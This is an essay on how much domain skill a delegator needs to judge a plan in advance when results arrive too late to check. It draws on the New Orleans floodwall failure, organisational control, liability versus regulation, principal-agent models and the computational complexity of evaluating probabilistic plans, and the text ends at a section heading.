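# Judging a plan before acting: how much domain skill a delegator needs when results cannot be checked in time

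## Checking results and judging plans

A person who delegates a task can decide whether to accept the work by looking at how it turned out, or by judging beforehand how it is likely to turn out. When a plumber fixes a leaking pipe, anyone can turn the water back on and see whether the repair holds. A city that commissions a flood barrier against a storm that may come in forty years cannot check the work this way, because on a calm day a barrier that will fail looks the same as one that will hold. By the time a storm tests it, the city has spent the money and put houses behind the wall, and the engineers who designed it have retired. City officials therefore have to predict from the design how the barrier will perform. How much engineering they must know to do this is an open question, as is whether sound general reasoning, other experts or small trials can make up for what they lack. The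 same question arises wherever people must act on a plan before they can see its results.

The *delegator* hands over a task and must decide whether to accept the work or act on it. The *delegate* does the work or proposes the plan. Either may be a person, an institution or an AI system. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for passing tasks between people and machines, allows for a human or an AI in either role. *Result-checking* means judging delegated work by its observed outcome, which economists call ex post evaluation. *Plan evaluation* means judging a plan before anyone carries it out, by the effects the judge expects, which economists call ex ante evaluation.

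*Domain competence* is skill in a particular field, and it has three parts: finding plans, predicting their effects and carrying them out. People usually develop these together, but a person can have one without another. An apprentice plumber may solder well when given instructions but not know which joint to open. A retired surgeon whose hands shake can still predict how an operation will go. The householder with the wet floor has none of the three skills but still gets the pipe mended.

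### Why the ignorant delegator manages

The householder manages because success is easier to recognise than to produce. A lock with four dials has ten thousand combinations. Finding the right one by trial could take a day, but someone who is given it can confirm in seconds that the lock opens, without knowing anything about locks. Much delegated work is similar. The delegate does the *search*, finding a good plan among the many possible ones, and the delegator checks the result. Tomašev and colleagues call a task verifiable to the extent that validating its outcome is easy and takes few resources. They note that for the most verifiable tasks, such as mathematical proofs or formally verified code, the delegator need not trust the delegate at all.

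Repetition also helps, because a householder whose pipe leaks again can call a different plumber and keep using the one whose repairs last. After some years, the household has good plumbing even though no one in it understands plumbing.

In the *Politics* (III.11), Aristotle argued that in some arts the maker is neither the only judge of the product nor the best one. He was answering the view that only people with special knowledge of an art are fit to judge its products. He said that the master of a house judges it better than the builder, the pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and the guest judges a feast better than the cook. The pilot has expertise from years of using rudders, though not from making them, whereas the guest has only a palate. But all three judge the product after it has been made.

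Plato had considered the same example, but before the meal is served. In the *Theaetetus*, Socrates allows for the sake of argument that each of us is the best judge of the pleasure we are having or have had, which would make a guest a better judge than the cook of how much he enjoys the meal. While the banquet is still being prepared, however, a guest with no training in cookery is a worse judge than the cook of how much pleasure it will give. Socrates adds the case of a layman and a physician who disagree about whether a fever is coming, and he puts laws in the same category because a state passes them for future benefits.

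### What result-checking requires

The diner's advantage rests on conditions that a meal happens to satisfy. There are four:

1. The delegator can see the outcome and tell a good one from a bad one.
2. The outcome arrives before the next decision that depends on it.
3. The delegator can trace the outcome to the work, as opposed to luck or to something that would have happened anyway.
4. The delegator can survive a failure and correct it.

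The leaking pipe meets all of them. A wet floor is easy to see and appears within minutes or days, pipes do not mend themselves, and the worst case is a ruined carpet and a second bill.

Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, gave nearly the same list while disputing the assumption, common in economics, that experience will cure people of bad decisions. Learning from results, they argued, needs accurate and immediate feedback, which managers, entrepreneurs and politicians often lack. Their outcomes come late and are hard to attribute to any one action. Chance makes the feedback less reliable, especially when the outcomes that matter are improbable. Nobody sees what the rejected option would have brought, and most important decisions come up only once. Tversky and Kahneman were writing about people who make decisions for a living and are close to the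 consequences. A delegator who knows the field less well and is further from the consequences is no better placed to learn from results.

Lateness, noise and the single attempt each do their damage differently, and it is worth seeing how.

**Lateness.** The flood barrier and its forty years are based on a real case. In 1965 Congress authorised levees and floodwalls for New Orleans to withstand a hurricane that the planners expected about once in 200 years. Mittal (2005) reports in *Hurricane Protection*, a Government Accountability Office statement to the US Senate, that the Army Corps of Engineers inspected every completed part each year from 2001 to 2004 and found all of them in acceptable condition. These inspections dealt with maintenance and could not show whether the design would withstand the storm. A storm that rare has only about an 18 per cent chance of occurring in any forty years.

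On 29 August 2005, during Hurricane Katrina, a 450-foot stretch of floodwall on the 17th Street Canal slid away while the water was still about five feet below the top of the wall, well under the level the designers had planned for. In *The New Orleans Hurricane Protection System* (2007), the American Society of Civil Engineers' review panel traced the failure to the design. The engineers had assumed a soil strength of 0.19 tons per square foot, but the soil near the breach had a strength of about 0.13. They had also left a thin margin, aiming for resisting forces 1.3 times as large as the forces pushing the wall over. And they had not allowed for the gap that opens behind such a wall when high water pushes against it. Water fills the gap and cuts the margin by roughly 30 per cent, enough by itself to bring the wall to the point of sliding.

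A specialist could have found evidence of the danger before the storm. On the plot of soil tests, twice as many measurements fell below the strength the designers chose as above it. Recognising the danger required knowing what the line on the plot was for, and that clay under the middle of a levee is firmer than clay beside it because the weight above has compressed it. A city official reading the same papers would not have seen the danger. The official could recognise a flooded street, but that knowledge became useful only on the morning of the flood.

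A delegator may get a result in time and still learn little from it, because results are noisy. The Maeslant Barrier near Rotterdam, a pair of floating gates, protects more than 1.5 million people. *Storm Surge Clusters, Multi-Peak Storms and Their Effect* (Bakker, Rovers and Mooyaart, 2025) reports that Dutch law requires the barrier to fail on fewer than one closure request in a hundred. Suppose a minister with no engineering knowledge wanted to check this by results. A barrier at the legal limit closes 99 times in a hundred, and one that fails ten times as often closes 90 times in a hundred, so a single successful closure hardly tells them apart. Even the worse barrier has a 35 per cent chance of closing ten times in a row. In the statistics the paper uses, water gets high enough to require a closure about once in ten years, so the minister would need about a century to collect even this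 weak evidence.

The *Maeslant Barrier* page of Rijkswaterstaat, the agency in charge, describes a purpose-built model that calculates the risk of the gates not closing. The agency uses it to decide what to test, repair and replace. This is a *predictive model*, meaning anything that lets a judge estimate what will happen if a plan goes ahead. It can be a calculation like this one, an explicit theory, or an experienced person's trained intuition. The minister can read the calculated risk, but judging whether to believe it takes engineering knowledge.

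A *one-off decision* is one that the delegator cannot repeat or undo, so its outcome cannot guide another try. Tversky and Kahneman put such a choice to a group of physicians. A forty-year-old patient has a tumour and will die within a month without treatment, and only one of two treatments is possible. Radical surgery carries a 20 per cent chance of imminent death and an 80 per cent chance of a normal life for about 30 more years. A moderate treatment gives a normal life for about 18 more years for certain. A patient who has to accept or refuse a surgeon's advice will see part of the outcome promptly and unmistakably, but will have no second attempt in which to apply the lesson.

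A patient's death in surgery would not show that the advice was bad. Surgery offers 24 years on average, against 18 for the alternative, and one patient in five dies of it even when the recommendation was sensible. Whether a decision is a one-off depends on who is judging it. The patient has the operation once, but a hospital that performs it several hundred times can count the deaths and adjust what it recommends.

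Whether a task can be undone is separate from whether its result can be checked. Tomašev and colleagues list reversibility and verifiability as distinct properties of a task. They give deleting a database as an example of an irreversible act, yet anyone can verify that the database is gone.

Supervising the work as it proceeds is of little help to a delegator who cannot use results and does not know the domain. Someone who does not know what a good weld looks like, for example, cannot judge a weld by watching the welder. In *Organizational Control: Two Functions*, Ouchi and Maguire (1975) studied employees across five levels of hierarchy and distinguished control by personal surveillance from control by measured output. They found surveillance where people know which means lead to which ends, since a supervisor needs that knowledge to give appropriate instruction.

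### Open-ended work

In the cases so far, everybody agrees on what success would be, such as a dry street, a closed gate or a living patient. Much delegated work lacks even that agreement. Ought, a research organisation that studied how to get useful answers from experts whose motives and work the asker cannot vouch for, separated closed tasks from open-ended ones in *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* (2019). Its closed tasks include winning a game of Go, raising a company's revenue and persuading Bob to buy a book. The open-ended counterparts are designing a great board game, raising the value the company creates for society and finding a book that will help Bob. A large part of an open-ended task is working out what it would mean to do it well.

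The revenue example slightly overstates how easily results can be checked. Anyone can see whether revenue rose, but a delegator deciding whether to keep the new sales director needs to know whether the director affected it, which the figure doesn't show. A task can therefore be closed in Ought's sense and still fail the test of traceability.

Ought's central claim is that with open-ended work the person asking can "neither easily check outcomes nor the experts' full reasoning". The outcomes may take many years to appear and be hard to interpret when they do. More fundamentally, the asker cannot easily check the reasoning because they went to an expert for knowledge, context or capacity that they lack. Ought's running example is a person deciding between glasses and laser eye surgery. One expert advises against the operation because the risk of complications outweighs the benefits. Another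 recommends it because over ten years it will repay its cost in money and time. To a layman the two answers may well sound equally reasonable, and the person has to choose before the ten years have shown which was right.

On Ought's account, the asker can still examine how the experts reached their answers and weigh the arguments for and against, with the help of smaller questions that the asker *can* check. This is plan evaluation, but Ought does more to locate the difficulty than to show that anyone can overcome it. The word "easily" also leaves room for some checking of results. A patient can usefully check that a quoted complication rate appears in the trial the surgeon cites, but the patient still won't know from this whether the trial's subjects had similar eyes, or whether that matters.

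People will increasingly have to decide whether to act on plans that AI systems propose, including in fields where the system knows more than they do. Tomašev and colleagues expect AI agents to delegate to one another and to humans, so an AI with gaps in its abilities may also have to judge the plans of others.

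## The argument, premise by premise

A delegator who has managed by checking results must manage some other way once the results are out of reach. The argument that this other way takes domain competence has six premises:

1. A delegator hands over a task because they lack competence in its domain.
2. Result-checking makes up for the lack, because it requires only that the delegator recognise success.
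3. When the outcome comes late, or there is only one attempt, the delegator has no result to look at before committing.
4. The decision must then rest on what the delegator expects the plan to do.
5. Forming that expectation takes a predictive model of the domain.
6. Such a model is a large part of domain competence.

The delegator therefore needs much of the competence whose absence was the reason for delegating.

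If this is right, delegation can still be worthwhile, because the planner's search and labour are worth paying for even when the buyer can judge the plan. But the buyer would need to know more than the householder with the leaking pipe.

### Why people delegate, and what results tell them

People delegate for many reasons besides ignorance. A senior programmer gives a routine job to a junior colleague because her own time is worth more elsewhere, although she would have done it better. The argument does not apply to her, or to the retired surgeon, who can still predict results. The competence missing in premise 1 has to include the ability to predict, because a delegator with that ability already has what the conclusion says they need. The argument therefore applies only to people like the patient, the minister and the city official.

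Premise 2, that checking results requires little knowledge, has good support from ordinary business. *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (Ouchi, 1979) describes the parts division of a large company, where 22 people bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers. They could not have known how to make all of these items. A buyer sent a description of the part to three or four makers, compared their prices, considered what he knew about their honesty and past performance, and placed an order. He did not have to work out whether a maker's process was the most efficient one, and the department could sample the goods when they arrived. The warehouse that stored the same items employed about 1,400 people, roughly 150 of them managers, and its foremen spent their days watching how others worked. Part of this difference in staffing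 arises because moving goods takes more people than ordering them.

But recognising success can take skill too. A publisher who reads no Japanese can count a translation's sales but cannot tell whether it is faithful to the original. Such cases narrow premise 2, but they don't help the ignorant delegator, who now has trouble judging even prompt results. The parts division had a similar problem with some of its more unusual parts, which only one or two firms could make. Those contracts needed closer evaluation.

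One objection to premise 3 is that a delegator who has no results for this plan may have many for similar plans. A city planning a flood barrier can ask how barriers have performed elsewhere. That evidence is useful, but somebody has to decide which cases are alike. A wall that has stood for decades on firm clay is a poor guide to one on soft clay, and a person who knows nothing about soil would not think to ask about the clay. The delegator might also avoid having to judge the plan by making the delegate pay for any failure. A builder who must compensate the owner if a house collapses has a reason to be careful, whether or not the owner understands foundations. This works only if the builder is still in business when the house collapses and can afford the bill.

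### From the missing result to the predictive model

A patient who cannot judge an operation may judge the surgeon instead. This is consistent with premise 4, because she still consents on the expectation that the operation will help. It challenges premise 5, because her expectation comes from trust in the surgeon and does not require a model of her own. Her trust does need some basis, and the obvious one is the surgeon's record of past operations, which is itself a collection of results. An engineer whose barriers have never been through a storm has no such record.

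Premise 5 also covers people who recognise a bad plan at sight, because trained intuition counts as a predictive model in the sense used here. An experienced loan officer may turn down an application in a minute without being able to say what would go wrong, but she acquired that intuition by seeing many loans go bad. But if anything that beats guessing counts as a model, premise 5 becomes true by definition, and we can no longer use it to work out how much domain knowledge a judge must have.

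Patterns learned outside the domain are a harder problem for the argument. Someone who knows nothing about bridges can reject a design because its costs don't add up or because it gives two different figures for the same span, without predicting how the bridge would behave. But she couldn't approve a design just because its figures were correct and consistent, since the bridge might still fall down. Premise 5 is therefore much more secure for accepting plans than for rejecting them. A delegator who is free to turn down every doubtful proposal may get by with little domain knowledge. A city on a low coast can't keep turning down barrier proposals for long, because having no barrier is also a plan, and somebody ought to predict its effects.

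The usual objection to premise 6 is that a restaurant critic can judge food without being able to cook. But that critic, like Aristotle's guest, judges a finished dish rather than a plan. A better example would be a critic who can tell from a recipe that the sauce will curdle, although her own sauces curdle too. If such people exist, as the retired surgeon suggests, then someone can predict how a task will turn out without being able to do it. Premise 6 still holds, because it requires only that the predictive model be a large part of competence. It is less clear how large. Much of a cook's training goes into speed, timing and handling a knife, and a critic could skip all of that. But if finding a good recipe mostly means foreseeing how each candidate would turn out, she has skipped rather little of what it takes to plan a meal.

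### How much skill the conclusion requires

"Much of the competence" is vague, and people who accept the argument could come away with any of three beliefs:

- **Parity:** the judge needs as much skill as the planner.
- **Prediction only:** the judge must foresee effects as well as the planner does, but need not be able to find plans or carry them out.
- **Some skill:** the judge needs more domain knowledge than result-checking would have required, though perhaps far less than the planner has.

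The New Orleans floodwall shows how much these standards differ. Under parity, a city official would have needed the skill to design the wall. Under prediction only, the official would have needed to see the danger in the plot of soil tests. Some skill might have meant knowing enough to ask whether the engineers had measured the soil beside the levee separately from the soil beneath it, and to notice an evasive answer.

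The six premises establish prediction only, provided that the delegator can neither rely on a trustworthy person's expectation nor settle the matter with patterns from outside the domain. If either of these helps, the argument shows at most that the delegator needs some skill, which is still more than the householder had. Establishing parity would require a further premise, that nobody can foresee the effects of plans they could not have found or carried out, and the critic and the surgeon both count against it.

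### The same problem in management and in law

Researchers in two other fields came to the same difficulty with different concerns. Ouchi wanted to know how an organisation can get people with partly conflicting aims to cooperate. Managers, he reasoned, can monitor only what people do or what comes of it. His study with Maguire had tied watching to knowledge of how the work produces its result. Crossing this knowledge with the ability to measure outputs gives four cases:

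| | Managers know how the work produces the result | Managers do not know |
|---|---|---|
| **They can measure the result** | Watch the work or measure the result (Apollo moon programme) | Measure the result (women's fashion boutique) |
| **They cannot measure the result** | Watch the work (tin-can plant) | Do neither, and rely on selection, shared values and ritual (research laboratory) |

In the tin-can plant, a supervisor who sees every machine and worker follow the right steps knows, without looking at a can, that the plant is producing good ones. The boutique owner has no idea what makes a good fashion buyer, so she could not write rules for one, but she can compare her buyers by sales, profit margins, how fast their stock sells and how much they have to mark down the leftover dresses. She is an example of the ignorant delegator in premise 2, and she does well.

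In the Apollo programme, everyone could see whether the capsule had reached the moon and returned. Measuring that result would have been cheaper than posting hundreds of ground controllers to monitor every step. Ouchi explained that the controllers were used because even a single failure would have been unacceptable. Premise 3 therefore applies here even though the outcome was quick and unmistakable. The managers knew the process well enough to judge it, and they relied on that knowledge because they could not risk learning from a failed mission.

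The research laboratory has neither kind of information. Nobody can write down the steps that lead to a discovery, and its value may take ten to fifty years to become clear. According to Ouchi, such a laboratory recruits people whose long schooling has given them the right values, then rewards outward signs of those values, such as publishing in journals and attending professional meetings. He called this clan control. The organisation is in effect judging the delegate instead of the plan. Clan control was designed to deal with divided loyalties, and a committed scientist can still spend thirty years on a mistaken idea. The table therefore supports the inference that a delegator who lacks results needs knowledge of the process, but the laboratory is evidence that organisations also carry on without either, by trusting people whose work they cannot assess.

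In law, the corresponding choice is between liability, where a court makes a party pay for harm after it happens, and regulation, where an authority prescribes precautions beforehand. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four considerations for choosing between them: whether the authority or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the parties could pay in full for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run.

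A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983), quantifies the loss from a regulator's ignorance. A party spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident. The harm *h* from an accident differs from party to party, and each knows its own. Society does best when every party minimises *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A regulator who knows only the distribution of *h* must set one standard for everybody, and the best one is the level of care that suits the average harm. Under liability, each party uses its own knowledge of *h*. But it cannot lose more than its assets *y*, and victims sue only with probability *q*, so it minimises *x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)* and tends to take too little care.

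Suppose there are equal numbers of small factories, where an accident does $4,000 of harm, and large ones, where it does $196,000. Spending *x* thousand dollars on safety reduces the chance of an accident to 1/(1 + *x*). The ideal is to spend $1,000 at a small factory and $13,000 at a large one, which makes the average cost of precautions and accidents $15,000 per factory. A regulator who cannot tell the factories apart would require each to spend $9,000, raising the average cost to $19,000. Under liability, if victims always sue and every owner has $100,000 to lose, the average cost is only $15,800. It rises to $23,100, which is worse than under regulation, if every owner has only $25,000, because the owners of large factories then disregard most of the harm they could cause.

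The $4,000 gap between the regulator's result and the ideal is the cost of judging beforehand without enough knowledge. A court that judges afterwards only has to measure the harm. This agrees with premise 5. But the regulator in the model fully understands how precautions reduce accidents and lacks only a fact about each factory, which an excellent engineer could also lack. Shavell's comparison therefore shows that judging in advance takes more knowledge than judging results, but not that the extra knowledge is the planner's kind of skill.

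Shavell also considered a regulator who knows something the parties do not. A health agency, for example, might know how toxic a chemical is when the factories using it do not. In such cases, regulation can correct the parties' mistakes. The six-premise argument assumes an ignorant delegator and a knowledgeable delegate, but in practice each may have part of what a good prediction needs.

Using regulation and liability together is often better than using either alone. If liability leads the riskiest parties to take more care than the regulator requires, the regulator can set a lower standard and burden the safer parties less. A delegator with modest knowledge could likewise set minimum requirements and leave the rest to a delegate who will have to pay for failure. This supports having some domain skill rather than relying on prediction alone, but the argument weakens as the possible harm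 grows beyond what the delegate could pay, as it would if an engineering firm's mistake flooded a city.

### Approving what one has not studied

A delegator who lacks the knowledge to judge a plan usually still has to approve it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) analyze how much control that approval gives the delegator. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision.

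In their model a principal (the delegator) employs an agent (the delegate) to look into several possible projects. The projects look identical to anyone who has not studied them, and at least one is so bad that picking blindly would be worse than doing nothing. By putting in effort, the principal learns what every project would yield with probability *E*, and otherwise learns nothing. The agent learns the same with probability *e*. The best project for the principal is worth *B* to her. The agent's favourite is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests agree. Her expected payoff is

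*u = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)*,

where *g(E)* is the cost of her effort. If she is informed, she chooses her own best project and overrules the agent where they differ. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, because *αB* is better than nothing and she has no basis for choosing anything else. If neither is informed, they do nothing.

Suppose *B* is 100, *α* is 0.6 and *e* is 0.5. A principal who never studies the projects can expect 30, and one who is certain to understand them can expect 100 before the cost of learning, so knowledge is worth up to 70. If the agent fully shared her interests and were informed nine times in ten, she could expect 90 without studying, and knowledge would be worth only 10.

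A principal who has not studied the projects keeps the right to refuse a proposal but has no reason to use it, so real authority passes to the agent. Aghion and Tirole show that this is more likely when she oversees too many activities or has to decide quickly. Their examples are company directors and outside members of a thesis jury, who generally have to accept the thesis if they get involved only after it arrives.

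The model qualifies the argument's conclusion. A delegator needs competence to *judge* a plan, but one with a capable, well-disposed delegate may do nearly as well by approving whatever plan arrives. However, the model leaves out honest error. Its agent either knows every payoff exactly or knows that he knows nothing, so the principal's only worry is that his interests differ from hers. An engineer may want the wall to stand as much as the city does and still misjudge the soil. To allow for such mistakes, the principal would have to lower her estimate of *α*, but she cannot tell by how much if she cannot read the plan.

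The delegator has one defence that requires less knowledge. If some projects would seriously harm her, she can refuse to approve anything until the agent gives her evidence that rules them out. Aghion and Tirole note that this works when the information is "hard", meaning she can verify it once he provides it. A signed contract with a supplier may be hard information to almost anyone, but a table of soil strengths is hard only to someone who can interpret it.

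Aghion and Tirole also give a reason for a delegator not to know too much. The agent studies the projects in the hope of getting his favourite, but a well-informed principal often overrules him, so he puts in less effort and has fewer proposals to make. A principal can therefore gain from being too busy to interfere. But they also find that a principal has more reason to keep control of a decision when it matters more to her than to the agent. Many one-off decisions that could end in ruin are of this kind, and for them being able to refuse a bad plan may be worth some loss of the agent's initiative.

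### Learning to do the task first

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a small non-profit, has a rule for his staff that would prevent the problem. They should not delegate anything they do not know how to do themselves, unless they have no alternative or the task is highly specialised. If a toilet is blocked, the staff member should bring in a plumber, ask what he would do, and then do the repair with the plumber standing by. The next time, the staff member can hire someone, knowing how long the job takes and what good work looks like. For a lawsuit, Habryka advises hiring a lawyer but also drafting a defence with the help of a language model, and going over it with the lawyer until the main constraints are clear.

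Habryka's reasons are close to those behind the argument. Delegators who do not know what good performance looks like will probably choose someone incompetent, and a delegate who notices that the delegator has no standard can get away with poor work. His rule differs from parity, though, because he expects people to delegate to others who are ten times faster or better than they are. He wants the delegator to have all three parts of domain competence at a beginner's level, which he thinks takes little time. He estimates that learning enough to renovate a kitchen took him about 20 hours.

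One critic replied that doing a task and evaluating someone else's work on it are related but quite different skills. Another pointed out that engineering managers cannot always reproduce the work of the people they manage, although they should be able to follow it. Habryka's own exception for electrical wiring supports the critics. He does not encourage people to install it themselves, because it is dangerous, but he believes that someone who understands the steps can judge how difficult a job is. If understanding is enough for wiring, then doing the work is one way to gain that understanding, not a requirement. It is often a good way, because obvious failures, such as a toilet that still leaks, make it hard for people to deceive themselves about whether they understand the work.

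The rule rests on Habryka's experience of managing a small team, and he accepts that it may not suit a large organisation. It also relies on prompt results, which the cases at issue here lack. A beginner learns plumbing quickly because each attempt succeeds or fails within minutes. A New Orleans official who had spent a month helping to build the floodwall would have learned a good deal about pouring concrete, but would not have discovered the mistake about the soil, because at the end of the month the canal would have been calm and the wall still standing.

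## Why a finished plan still has to be predicted

The official who spent a month pouring concrete could object that the engineers had the harder job, because they had to design the wall and the official only had to check the design. Checking an answer is usually easier than producing one. If that is also true of plans, a judge may need only a small part of the planner's skill, even when the results will come too late to help.

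### Problems that come with a test

Computer scientists have an exact version of this intuition. A sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a filled-in grid in a couple of minutes by confirming that no row, column or box repeats a digit. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) uses the same puzzle to explain NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. "Easy" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. P is the class of problems that a computer can also *solve* that quickly.

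Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems outside P, but nobody has proved it. The blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) ranks the question as the biggest open problem in mathematics. Its example is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But a computer can check a proposed list of 300 names by looking up 44,850 pairs.

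In both examples, the checker has the complete test. The rules of sudoku fit in a sentence, the friendship records are complete, and the grid or list contains everything the test applies to.

It can be easy to check whether a plan is good enough and much harder to check whether it is the best. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, with a length of 855,597 units on a mathematical map. Anyone with the data could confirm the length by adding up the distances. But according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, proving that no shorter route existed took another fourteen months and the equivalent of about 85 years of work by a single computer. A delegator can easily check whether a proposed route fits a fixed budget, but not whether it is the best route, because that depends on all the routes nobody has proposed.

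Checking has gone furthest in mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (2026), Alpöge does not yet fully understand the parts that Claude worked out. He can still rely on them because a program called Lean checks every logical step and rejects any that does not follow. Human readers are less dependable. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four colour theorem for eleven years before one of them found the error. Even with Lean, a person needs some mathematics to confirm that the statement it checked really is the Riemann hypothesis, though far less than the proof required.

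A floodwall comes with no such test. The city can say in a sentence that it wants a wall that holds back a storm of a given size, but the drawings show only the wall, not what will happen during the storm. Somebody has to predict that before the official can judge whether the design meets the requirement.

### Choosing and counting

Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998) showed in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* how much work a finished plan saves the judge when the plan's actions have uncertain effects. Their planner has a model that lists yes-or-no facts about the world, the available actions, and the probability that each action changes each fact.

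Their example is a sand castle. Digging a moat works half the time. Building the castle works half the time if there is a moat and a quarter of the time if there isn't, and a failed attempt destroys an existing moat half the time. Suppose the plan is to dig twice and then build. After two digs there is a moat with probability 3/4, so the castle goes up with probability

*3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.4375*.

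Two longer plans each have three digs and two attempts at building. In one, the child does all the digging first, and the chance of success is about 0.656. In the other, the child saves the third dig until after the first attempt at building, and the chance is about 0.672. Someone who has both plans on paper and knows every probability involved still has to calculate the overall chances to find out which plan is better.

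The sum is short because two yes-or-no facts allow only four states of the beach. Thirty such facts allow more than a billion, even if the model describing them fits on a few pages. A plan can then play out in an enormous number of ways, and the judge needs to know the total probability of those that end well.

Littman and colleagues measured how hard this is with puzzles about logical formulas, which join yes-or-no variables with "and", "or" and "not". Asking whether *some* setting of the variables makes a formula true is an NP question, because one setting that works proves the answer is yes. Asking whether *most* settings make it true is a question in the class PP, short for probabilistic polynomial time. One setting that works can't prove that most do, and nobody knows of any other short proof that would always settle the question.

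They combined the two questions in a problem they named E-MAJSAT. A player chooses the values of the first *k* of a formula's *n* variables, and coin tosses decide the rest. The question is whether the player can make the formula true for most of the possible tosses. If *k* equals *n*, nothing is left to chance and this is an ordinary NP question. If *k* is zero, the player chooses nothing and only the PP question of counting outcomes remains. In between, the player has to choose well and also count outcomes to know whether the choice was good. Problems of this kind make up the class NP^PP, in which a solver guesses an answer and then checks it with a PP computation.

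Suppose the engineers make 20 yes-or-no choices about a floodwall, and chance determines 30 yes-or-no conditions of soil, weather and workmanship. There are about a million possible designs, and each could meet about a billion combinations of conditions. An official who receives a finished design no longer has to think about the other designs, but still has to think about the billion combinations of conditions this one could meet.

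Littman and colleagues proved that this division holds in general. Their plan-evaluation problem is to decide whether a given plan's chance of success exceeds a given threshold. The plan-existence problem is to decide whether any plan of limited size has a chance of success above the threshold. They call a problem "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it.

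| Model and type of plan | Evaluating a given plan | Deciding whether a good plan exists |
|---|---|---|
| Model lists every state; plan is a fixed sequence or branches without loops | PL-complete (fast) | NP-complete |
| Compact model; plan is a fixed sequence or branches without loops | PP-complete | NP^PP-complete |
| Compact model; plan may contain loops | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

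When the model lists every possible state separately, a plan is quick to evaluate but hard to find, as with a sudoku solution. But nobody can write such a list for a world with more than a few dozen facts. With a compact model, evaluation is hard too. Every NP problem is also in PP, so in the worst case evaluating a finished plan is at least as hard as *solving* a sudoku of the same size. If the plan can also repeat its steps, having a finished plan doesn't make the judge's task any easier by this measure. Evaluating a plan and deciding whether a good one exists are then both complete for PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

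As with P and NP, nobody has proved that PP problems lack a fast solution, but there is some recent evidence about counting. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes proofs that Anthropic and OpenAI released on the same day in November. They show that no reasonably small circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a number calculated from a grid of numbers and a standard example of a hard counting problem. This rules out one kind of shortcut for counting but leaves others open.

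These results concern exact answers in the hardest cases. A judge who has the model can still estimate a plan's chance of success by having a computer simulate the plan many times, with chance events decided at random, and count how often it succeeds. Ten thousand runs will usually give the chance of success to within about one percentage point. That is too coarse for a risk of one in a million, but it is enough for many decisions, and running the simulation takes no knowledge of floodwalls. Finding a good plan may remain difficult, since Littman and colleagues knew of no proof that simulation makes the worst cases of planning any easier. The objection therefore has a good deal of force if the judge has the model.

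But the judge needs a model of what each action does. Littman and colleagues assume that the planner already knows the correct probability of every effect of every action, and that the judge in their evaluation problem knows these probabilities too. A delegator who doesn't know the domain lacks them, and a faster computer will not provide them.

### How errors in the model add up

A roughly correct model may not be enough for a delegator, because how wrong its prediction can be depends on both the size of the error at each step and the number of steps.

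Statisticians often measure the gap between two probability distributions by their *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. If one forecast gives a 70 per cent chance of rain and another gives 71, and the only alternative is a dry day, the distance is 0.01. Suppose that at every step of a plan, the judge's prediction of what happens next is within *e* of the truth by this measure. Over *H* steps, the error in the predicted chance of success is then at most *H* times *e*:

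*|predicted chance − true chance| ≤ H · e*.

We can see why by starting with the judge's model for the whole plan and correcting it one step at a time. Each correction changes the predicted chance of success by at most *e*, and after *H* corrections the prediction is right.

With fifty steps and an error of 0.01 per step, the bound is 0.5, which would make the prediction nearly worthless. A more careful calculation lowers the worst case to *1 − (1 − e)^H*, or about 0.39, and a simple oversight can produce an error of that size. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of ruining the project and the judge believes that every step is safe, the judge will expect certain success, but the true chance is *0.99^50*, or about 0.61. A judge who is sometimes too optimistic and sometimes too pessimistic may do much better, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

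The judge's model also has to be right only about the situations that the plan leads to. Someone judging a plan to drive to the coast by motorway needs to know about motorway traffic but can be wrong about the mountain road, while the person who chose the motorway needed some idea of both. A finished plan therefore reduces what the judge must know, and the reduction grows with the number of alternatives that the planner had to consider. It is smaller when the judge must choose between rival plans, because the model then has to be right about each of them. The judge also has to foresee where the plan will lead, and a driver who doesn't know that the motorway closes in high winds may end up on the mountain road.

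Small errors can change a choice as well as a forecast. Suppose one plan has five steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of working, and another has two steps, each with a 75 per cent chance. Either plan fails if any of its steps fails. The longer plan is slightly better:

- five steps at 0.9: 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59
- two steps at 0.75: 0.75² ≈ 0.56

A judge who puts each of the five steps at 0.85 instead of 0.9 will calculate the plan's chance of success as 0.85⁵, or about 0.44, and choose the shorter plan. An error of five points per step becomes an error of nearly fifteen points for the plan. The mistake does little harm here because the two plans are almost equally good. But the same judge would also prefer a two-step plan with a 0.67 chance of success at each step, even though its true chance of success is only 0.45, about fourteen points lower than the five-step plan's.

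A judge who is equally pessimistic about both plans still makes the wrong choice. If the judge also takes five points off each step of the 75 per cent plan, that plan's estimated chance of success falls only to 0.49, which is still above 0.44. A judge who marks down every step equally will therefore tend to favour short plans. Correcting this requires domain knowledge of how reliable the particular steps are.

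### The dispute over verification and generation

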